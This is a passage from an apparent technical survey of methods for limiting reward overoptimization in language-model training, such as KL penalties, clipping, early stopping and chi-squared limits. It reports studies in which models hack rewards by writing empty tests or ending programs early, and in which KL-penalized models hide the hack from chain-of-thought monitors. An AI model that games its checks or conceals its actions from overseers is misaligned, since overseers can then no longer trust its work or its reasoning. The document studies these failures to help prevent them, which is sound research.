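The 54-point difference at 1.5 billion parameters therefore overstates what the penalty adds to early stopping. A team that stopped before the collapse would have had at least the untrained model, which scored 37.5%, so the penalty's advantage over good stopping is at most 18 points. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty added 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between random seeds. Even with the penalty in both cases, the smaller model scored 20 points lower with the judge than with the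 program.

Even a correct checker can reward the wrong mix of skills. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems with a programmed reward and no penalty, and grouped the test questions by the initial model's accuracy on that type of problem. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it kept rising over the same period, from 87.0% to 87.9%, so the best stopping point differed between the two groups. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group was highest at the end of the run, at 16.2%.

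### Suppressing an exploit by preventing learning

A KL penalty can appear effective against hacking because the policy has barely changed. *ODIN* (2024) reports that a larger penalty coefficient β kept answers from growing excessively long, but also held the policy close to the initial model and lowered its evaluation score.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found the same trade-off in code. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medium and hard programming problems. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself, so an empty test function earned as much as a correct solution. They counted a response as hacking if it used this trick and its solution was wrong. They trained the model with a system prompt that cast it as a programmer, then tested it with that prompt and three others, including one that forbade hacking. The table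 shows averages over all four prompts.

| Training method | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only on responses without a system prompt | 44.2% | Below 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty prevented the hacking, but it also prevented most of the learning. The accuracy differences are uncertain because the unpenalized runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points under the training prompt, while the effect on hacking is far too large to be noise.

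The formula for the optimal policy predicts a different result. If a passing response earned 1 point more than a failing one, the optimum at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of passing by e^20, or almost 500 million. The model should then pass nearly every time on a problem it already solves one time in three. On problems it almost never solves, it should use the exploit in most responses unless the exploit's initial probability is extremely low. The penalized runs did neither, so they were probably far from their optimum. Stopping an unpenalized run before the exploit appeared might have given similar results, but the study doesn't include that comparison, and it reports only one penalty strength.

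In the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues kept a KL penalty of the same strength but calculated it on responses generated without a system prompt, while still training on the reward under the programmer prompt. This suppressed the exploit under all four prompts and kept the accuracy gain. They suggest that a model that does not hack by default has fewer chances to find the exploit by chance and be rewarded for it. Two penalties with the same β and the same reference can therefore have quite different effects if they are calculated on different prompts.

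### What published recipes do

Developers now often omit the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two influential examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues showed that plain PPO with rule-based rewards could keep improving a model's reasoning without a KL term. Yu and colleagues removed the term from GRPO for training on long chains of reasoning, arguing that a large divergence need not be a problem if it comes with better reasoning.

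Ackermann and colleagues also include the developers of GLM-4.5 and the open model Olmo among those who dropped the penalty, and give the same reason, that the model should be free to move far from its starting point. They cite the Kimi team's 2025 work as an example of keeping the penalty to stabilize training. The Kimi team later dropped it for Kimi K3, while NVIDIA and DeepSeek kept it in the modified forms described earlier.

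The GSM8K results support dropping the KL penalty when the check is sound, but not when the reward comes from a learned reward model or an AI judge. The programming study shows that a programmed check with an exploitable flaw is no safer than a judge. The recipes show that training can succeed without the penalty, but they are weak evidence about overoptimization because developers who leave it out have usually changed many other things at the same time.

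*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* raises the more basic objection that a KL limit only shrinks the set of policies that training can choose from. Training still picks the policy in that set with the highest proxy reward, even if the reward is high because of errors. The paper therefore recommends correcting the reward for its likely errors before adding any limit. This is sensible where a correction is available, but a team that doesn't know how its reward is wrong may still need a limit, even though it is a cruder protection.

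### What a fair comparison requires

These experiments disagree partly because they control for different variables. A fair comparison of a penalty with early stopping would have to meet at least four requirements.

A method's final score depends partly on how far it let the policy move, so it is better to compare methods at equal divergence by plotting true reward against KL divergence for whole runs, as Gao and colleagues did. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares two training algorithms in a similar way, varying the penalty strength to cover a range of divergences, but it plots the reward model's score instead of true reward. An algorithm could therefore look efficient in these plots partly because it exploits the reward model's errors.

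Policies with the same divergence have not necessarily been optimized to the same degree. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked very different when the researchers plotted gold reward against divergence, but much more alike when they plotted it against proxy reward.

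Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence can change which method looks better. In the penalty sweep, the penalized policies had the same gold reward as the others at equal divergence. At equal proxy reward, they had diverged less, so their gold reward was lower before the peak and higher after it. Reporting both plots would avoid the problem.

**Equal computation.** Without a penalty, divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected if the updates kept pushing in the same direction. A penalized run needs more steps to reach the same divergence. If an early-stopped run and a penalized run reach the same true reward, the early-stopped run usually uses less computation. If the penalized run does better, the extra steps may explain part of the improvement, so the unpenalized run should also be trained for that many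 steps, for example with a lower learning rate.

A KL penalty needs tuning before it can serve as a fair baseline, because testing only one strength can give the wrong idea of whether it helps. *InfoRM* reports results for policies trained against an ordinary reward model, comparing their responses to requests for help with those of a common opponent. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the policy trained without a penalty had a win rate of 28.8%, counting ties as half a win. A penalty with β = 0.1 lowered the win rate to 24.6%, while one with β = 0.001 raised it to 35.3%.

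The penalty's effect also depended on the learning rate. At β = 0.001, the penalty added about 6 points at the learning rate used above and 4 points at twice that rate, but made no difference at a fifth of it. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and a similar sensitivity may explain why they saw signs that their result would not always hold.

Early stopping and KL penalties look best when the experimenter uses the true reward to pick the checkpoint and β, respectively, which a real team can't do. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano labeled the training preferences, provided the stopping signal and judged the results. Every method therefore had an unusually good stopping signal, and the KL penalty's advantage might have been larger with a worse one. A more realistic test would use the same imperfect evaluation to choose the stopping point and β, then measure the chosen policies with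 a separate gold model or human judges not involved in the choice. It would also need several random seeds for each method, because a single run can peak early or late by chance.

None of the experiments above meets all four conditions. Gao and colleagues' sweep comes closest to meeting the one on divergence, and Ackermann and colleagues' experiment comes closest on tuning. The most informative next experiment would probably combine the two, repeating the AlpacaFarm runs with a fixed gold model and plotting the gold score against both divergence and proxy reward. If the penalized and unpenalized curves overlapped, the penalty's gains in the table would have come from tuning or from easier stopping. If the penalized curve were higher, the penalty would be changing what the policy learns.

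## When a small KL divergence hides a large failure

KL penalties and rules that stop training at a KL budget both assume that a policy with a small KL divergence from the initial model cannot have failed badly. This assumption holds when the divergence is tiny and the true reward is bounded. The share of probability that moves between two policies is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 nats can move at most about 7% of it. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average then changes by at most about 0.07. But the bound reaches 100% at 2 nats, so it gives no guarantee at the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set.

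Even at 0.01 nats, there is no such limit on the proxy reward if a single response can earn an enormous score by mistake.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy rewards of the initial model's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any chosen average proxy reward within any KL limit, however small. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the initial model's average as the divergence shrinks to zero. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure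 when it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is t⁻² for t ≥ 1. The initial model then makes an error above 10,000 once in 100 million responses, and such errors average 20,000. Now take a policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the initial model. Its KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats,

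and its average proxy reward is higher by 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. A penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract 0.001. If errors are independent of true reward, the average true reward has not changed at all.

The policy can get the same gain with a smaller divergence by going further into the tail. It gains 20 if only one in 100,000 of its responses has an error above 1 million, and the divergence is then 0.00015 nats.

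The proof follows the same steps. To gain c, the policy has to exceed t with a probability of about c/t, which costs roughly

(c/t) × ln[1 / P(error > t)] nats.

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, P(error > t) = e^(−t), so the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays near c. If the errors are exponential with mean 1, a policy can gain at most about 0.15 with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

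The formula for the KL-optimal policy fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. It divides by Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite at every β. The objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty. Strictly speaking, a language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values.

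### Light tails help only if the errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues proved that, by contrast, when the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the KL-optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Weakening the penalty therefore always helps eventually, and any overoptimization is temporary.

The same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors appears without a KL term. Suppose developers keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so the selected responses are of ordinary quality. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of true quality, the quality of the selected responses keeps rising. Replacing KL with another measure of distance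 therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption that is easy to violate. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the true reward. But the highest scores go almost entirely to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, so raising the score threshold never selects for a true reward above 1.

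The researchers also favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Light-tailed, independent errors would not make true reward fall, but errors that are larger on bad responses could, even without a heavy tail. This could happen if a reward model gives high scores to padding, for example. A heavy tail is therefore one way a KL limit can fail, but probably not the usual one today.

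### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random text is a poor substitute for the output of a real initial model.

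Tens of thousands of samples are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 100 million responses, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text, using a method normally used to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence the search found scored only 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the t⁻² example, a thousandth of that divergence produced a gain of 20.

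This is good evidence that these two models do not have the problem in a form this search could exploit. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might do better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to artificially make the rewards heavy-tailed for one set of experiments.

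A reward with a maximum avoids catastrophic Goodhart. A programmed test that gives a reward of 1 or 0 can never raise the average reward by more than 1, however badly the policy exploits it. Developers can also cap a learned reward, but this has a drawback if the true reward is heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the difference between large and ruinous losses.

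### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems prove that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think it more likely that, with a fixed β, proxy reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true reward could grow too.

They are more worried about a hard KL limit, or a β that adjusts to hold the divergence at a target. In a hypothetical case, the policy can change the quality of its normal responses, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. Once hacks provide most of the average proxy reward, the policy can make them more extreme at the same divergence by giving up quality in its normal responses or by hacking less often. Giving up quality loses far less proxy reward, so optimization would favor it, and true reward would end near the initial model's level.

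Training can reinforce extreme responses only if the policy samples them. In Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, the policy generated 2 million continuations. If it had stayed close to the initial model, it would have had about a 2% chance of producing even one response of a kind that the initial model produces once in 100 million samples. Training could still reach such responses in stages by first reinforcing more common, less extreme errors, and longer runs sample more responses.

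If training reaches such a policy, a KL budget is no better than a penalty, because a policy at 0.01 nats would never trigger it. The policy also wouldn't trigger a rule that resets the reference once the divergence passes a threshold. Clipping only delays the problem. If each update raises the probability of an extreme response by 20%, it takes 64 updates to go from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. Early stopping works if it uses an independent measure of true reward whose errors aren't extreme on the same responses. That measure would stay flat while the proxy rose sharply. A test on 500 responses would have only a 39% chance of including an extreme one, but it could show that quality had stopped improving without one.

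### Chi-squared divergence

The *chi-squared divergence* is much more sensitive to rare responses that become common:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. Both averages are over the trained policy's responses. In the t⁻² example, training makes the extreme responses 100,000 times as likely. When they make up 0.001 of the trained policy's responses, they add 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.0115 to the KL divergence. The table shows three ways to gain 20 in average proxy reward.

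| Errors the policy seeks | Frequency before | Frequency after | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Above 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 100 |
| Above 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000002 | 100 |

The reason to prefer chi-squared is that it limits how far a proxy's accuracy can deteriorate when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the proxy's error on response y. Its average size under the trained policy is the reference's average of [π/π_ref] × |e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

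√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reference's responses).

If that root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 at a chi-squared divergence of 3, and at most about 1 at a divergence of 100. The KL divergence and the error on the reference's responses are not enough to set such a limit.

The inequality is useful only if the mean squared error is finite. For a t⁻² tail, this mean is just barely infinite, so a policy could gain without bound by seeking errors at many thresholds at once, though the gain would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of the largest error. For a t⁻³ tail, the mean is finite and the inequality limits the gain.

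Under a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with its proxy reward, and gives zero probability to responses whose factor would be negative. Under a KL penalty, the factor rises exponentially. The earlier three-response example, where the exploit has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward, illustrates the difference. The penalty strengths here are set so that both policies get the same proxy reward.

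| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 nats |
| Chi-squared | 30% | 65% | 6% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.36 nats |

The chi-squared policy has both the higher true reward and the higher KL divergence, so a team choosing the policy with the lower KL would have picked the worse one. As with plain gradient training, the advantage depends on the exploit being rare under the reference policy, and a weak enough chi-squared penalty still leads to the exploit.

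A chi-squared budget is hard to monitor because a few responses account for nearly all of the total. If the policy gives an extreme response once in 1,000 samples, a set of 500 samples has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate would be close to zero.

### A guarantee that depends on coverage

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) introduced χPO, a variant of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of π/π_ref in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty remains because the derivation works only if every response keeps some probability.

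The change greatly lowers the limit on how much more likely any response can become. If rewards range from 0 to R, the limit is a factor on the order of 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 21 instead of almost 500 million.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

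√[ C × ln(N/δ) / n ].

Here n is the number of human comparisons, N is the number of policies that training could choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is the *coverage coefficient* of π′, equal to 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference. Suppose π′ always gives the same response. If the reference gives that response half the time, C is 2. If the reference gives it once in a million times, C is 1 million, and the same guarantee needs 500,000 times as many comparisons.

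So χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the data covers well, with little guarantee beyond that. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, even when a well-covered policy would be good enough. In one constructed problem, DPO fails at every value of β, because a small β makes it favor a response that the data gives no information about and a large β keeps it too close to the reference.

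The guarantee requires the set of possible policies to include the optimum of the penalized objective. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the proxy's errors come from having too few comparisons. If labelers consistently prefer the wrong thing, as when they rewarded GPT-2 for copying, more data and a better divergence only make the policy follow that preference more closely.

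Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With each method at its best setting, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it degrades less when β is badly chosen or training runs too long. Part of the reason is that the same β restrains χPO more, as shown by its policies' lower KL divergence from the reference. In the two-pass run, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass, so a team with a reliable way to tell when to stop would have needed χPO less.

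Zhang and colleagues studied Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. The policy in the t⁻² example has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but its Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats at order 2 and 8.1 at order 3. They proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy reward finite when the chance of a reward above t falls like exp(−t^θ), which is heavy-tailed for θ below 1. Their bound does not shrink to zero with the divergence, so it rules out unlimited gains but still allows ordinary reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover the t⁻² tail, which is heavier. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with rewards under adversarial attack, higher orders kept proxy and gold reward better aligned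 than KL did.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

A KL divergence can also look small because it is averaged over many actions, as developers often do when an agent acts many times in a row. Suppose a controller draws each insulin dose from a normal distribution, and training lowers the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The divergence is then 0.005 nats per dose. If doses vary independently, the expected total after 400 doses is lower by two standard deviations of that total. The divergence over the whole sequence is 2 nats, but the average per dose is still 0.005.

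Laidlaw and colleagues saw this happen in a simulator of diabetes patients where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave individual doses close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose still went far outside the healthy range. They proved that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Their alternative measures distance between the situations and actions that the two policies encounter, the same frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule tracks. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behavior, and measure each reward in standard deviations on that behavior. Then

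gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × { gain in proxy reward − √[(1 − r²) × χ²] },

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between those frequencies. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy has gained 0.8 standard deviations, true reward must have gained at least 0.25. The policy must not enter situations that the base policy never reaches, where the correlation gives no information.

A second network, trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart, estimates this divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

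| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL between actions | Chi-squared between situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The KL penalty prevented disaster in every task, but in glucose control and pandemic policy it gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. A penalty that measured situations recovered most of the possible gain in glucose control but little in the pandemic task. The pandemic result is consistent with a point made in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that any penalty of this kind needs a good enough reference policy or proxy to get close to the best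 true reward.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole response counts as one action, so the two ways of measuring distance are the same. The only remaining choice is which divergence to use, and it made little difference. True reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs. Both clearly beat the initial model's 16.37. The distinction between the two ways of measuring distance matters more for agents that use tools over many steps. It applies equally when a team stops training at a set average divergence per action. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring situations with KL does not solve the heavy-tail problem either.

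Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the guarantee by training against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units, the worst case is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in proxy reward. Any policy that gains g must have a chi-squared divergence of at least g², so this penalty applies only to movement beyond the necessary minimum. In the numerical example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.25 to 0.28. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The guarantee still excludes situations that the reference never visits, where the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad.

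### Staying where the reward model has data

Limiting divergence from the initial model treats that model as the center of the safe region. But a reward model is trained on a particular set of responses, and the region where it is accurate may extend much further in some directions than in others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), a method that limits the policy to that region directly.

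BSPO's reward model has two outputs. One scores a response, and the other predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward model's training data. A token counts as *supported* if this prediction gives it a probability above zero. In practice the threshold must be slightly above zero, because a neural network gives every token some probability. During PPO training, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to any text that continues with an unsupported token. It does not change the values of supported tokens, so a policy can make a rare but supported response common without being penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

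The researchers first tested whether support predicts accuracy. They paired responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then checked whether the proxy and a gold reward model scored the same response higher. The two reward models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training went on.

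They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With all three, gold reward rose throughout BSPO training and ended higher than with PPO alone, a KL penalty or ensembles of reward models. Policies trained with KL penalties of several strengths began to overoptimize at fairly small divergences, while BSPO's gold reward was still rising at larger ones. The direction a policy moves in evidently matters as well as the distance, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depended mainly on divergence.

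Dai and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of their method, each update improves the policy until it reaches the supported policy that scores highest under the reward model. But about a quarter of the reward model's judgments on supported responses were still wrong, and BSPO does nothing to stop a policy from exploiting those errors. For example, if long answers always won in the training data, they are supported, so BSPO would not stop a policy from favoring length. It also would not stop a policy from exploiting an extreme scoring error on a supported response, however rare the error. The method also works less well on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, which may have no supported response.

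## What each method asks of overseers and what it shows them

All of these methods leave errors that a policy can exploit, so the people overseeing a run have to notice when it does. Each method requires different decisions before training and puts different measurements in the training log, so what overseers can notice depends on the method.

### The KL penalty

A team using a KL penalty has to choose β before it knows how badly the reward will fail. It also needs a reference policy worth staying close to, and that policy is easily contaminated. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and trained smaller models to imitate them. Every solution had passed its test, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained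 to imitate the solutions first, it began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and eventually hacked 96% of problems. If the imitation-trained model served as the reference, a KL penalty would measure distance from a policy that had already learned the exploit.

Teams that apply a KL penalty normally log an estimate of the KL divergence, but they can also log it without applying a penalty. In an example from Lambert, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained without the penalty (β = 0). Its reward rose over about a million episodes, while the logged divergence rose and then fluctuated.

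The KL estimate averages over everything the policy writes, so it can easily hide a new exploit. If the reference produces an exploit once in 100,000 responses, the policy produces it in 2% of them, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is only 0.13 nats. Nobody would notice that in a run that has already drifted by 10 nats. Even a low total is weak evidence of safety, for reasons given in "When a small KL divergence hides a large failure".

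### Clipping

To use clipping, a team has to set ε and the number of updates, which it can do without knowing anything about the reward's flaws. Training code commonly logs the share of clipped samples. This share reflects the size of the latest update but doesn't measure how far the model has moved from the initial model.

The fraction of samples that fall outside the clipping range doesn't show how far a policy has moved from where it started. The robot controller described earlier shifts its mean by 0.2 standard deviations per update, which puts the probability ratio of about 31% of sampled actions outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. That percentage is the same whether a hundred shifts all go in one direction, leaving the controller 200 nats from where it started, or go up and down at random, leaving it about 2 nats away. If training takes only one gradient step per batch, the clipped fraction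 stays at zero however far the policy has moved.

A sudden rise in the clipped share is worth investigating because the learning rate may be too high, or the program that generates responses may compute different probabilities from the one that computes gradients. A team that relies on clipping has to log the divergence from the initial model separately to see total drift.

### Reference resets

A reset returns the logged KL divergence to zero. In the earlier padding example with β = 0.1, the log would look like this:

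| End of stage | Padded responses | Logged KL, from the latest reference | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 nats | 0.51 nats |
| 2 | 90% | 0.37 nats | 1.76 nats |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.07 nats | 2.21 nats |

A team that watched only the logged value would think the run was settling down, even though the policy had almost stopped giving concise answers. Adding up the logged values doesn't help, because their total is 0.95 nats, less than half of the true divergence.

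Overseers can fix this by keeping a copy of the initial model and measuring the divergence from it too. Running that model on every response would add computation to training, but a sample of responses from each checkpoint is enough to plot the curve.

Before each reference reset, the team has to judge whether the current policy is good enough to become the new reference. It should save the reference in use with each checkpoint in case that judgment is wrong. If the team restored an earlier policy but kept the newer reference, the penalty would pull the policy back toward whatever the newer reference had learned.

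### Early stopping

Early stopping needs both a signal whose errors differ from the reward's and someone with the authority to end the run when that signal starts to worsen. During overoptimization the logged reward is still rising, so the run looks successful, and the people responsible for its results will be tempted to wait for one more evaluation. A team that writes down before training starts what the stopping rule is and who will apply it leaves less room for argument.

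Overseers can't detect hacking from the reward curve alone, and they may miss it even if they read a few responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an AI agent that searches a run's logs for the step at which hacking began. The agent compares early and late checkpoints, because a single response can look fluent even when it uses a shortcut. In Wu and Tang's runs, hacking subsided and then returned, so a quiet period doesn't prove that a run is safe. The gradient norm may also be a useful warning sign, as it was in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs.

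### A KL penalty can make reasoning less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of hacking, either by reading it themselves or by using another model. A KL penalty can make this monitoring less effective.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used open models to try to reproduce Anthropic's findings about reward hacking. While reading transcripts, they noticed that a model trained with a KL penalty hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning, whereas a model trained without the penalty described the hack. AISI published their follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, in June 2026.

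In the follow-up, models trained on programming problems so hard that they solved fewer than 2% of them. The system prompt described ways to cheat the tests, such as ending the program before any test could fail, and included a request not to use them. The models earned reward for passing the tests and for putting their reasoning in the right format, but the content of the reasoning was not graded. The researchers called reasoning *unfaithful* if it did not match the output, for example if the model worked earnestly on the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a hack.

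Olmo-3-32B learned to hack both with and without the KL penalty, but its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty (β = 0.02) in all three random seeds. Qwen-2.5-32B, which had only one seed, reasoned unfaithfully about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it. The earlier study tried three values of β on four models, and all four learned to hack with most of those values. So the penalty left overseers with less information and did not reliably prevent hacking.

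### Why the penalty has this effect

On average, the KL penalty works like an extra reward of −β × ln(π/π_ref) for each token. When it covers reasoning tokens, it favors reasoning that the reference model would have produced, which is usually about solving the problem.

Suppose two responses end in the same hack and earn the same reward for passing the tests. One first describes the hack, in words whose total log-probability is 20 nats higher under the policy than under the reference model. The other reasons about the problem just as the reference model would. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty subtracts 0.4 from the first response's reward and nothing from the second's. The rewards are otherwise equal, so over many updates training tends to remove the description and keep the hack.

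The outcome changes if writing about the hack helps the model carry it out. A successful hack earned 4 points, so a description that raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points would gain more than the 0.4 points it lost. This ignores how the training algorithm rescales rewards. The researchers therefore expect the effect mainly where models can hack without written planning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in environments with known exploits, and the models could almost always produce the exploits without reasoning first.

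Olmo learned the same three hacks without the penalty and still described them. This is evidence against another explanation, that the models simply memorized hacks that worked on every problem.

The penalty made up only about 2 to 3% of the training loss, so it would be easy to overlook. The problem showed up faintly in the divergence on reasoning tokens, which was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful, but an overseer could easily take that as a good sign. Logging the divergence separately for reasoning and output would at least make the difference visible.

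### Partial remedies, and a possible trade-off

When the researchers calculated the penalty only on the final code, about half of the reasoning was still unfaithful. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training on outputs alone can affect reasoning, which may explain some of the remaining unfaithfulness. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Since the output follows from the reasoning, training also reinforces safe-looking reasoning that makes a safe-looking output more likely.

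Penalizing unfaithfulness directly worked better. The researchers subtracted half a point whenever an AI judge found a mismatch, and nearly all of the reasoning became faithful. But this makes the judge part of the reward, and the researchers are unsure whether models would eventually learn to satisfy the judge in some unwanted way.

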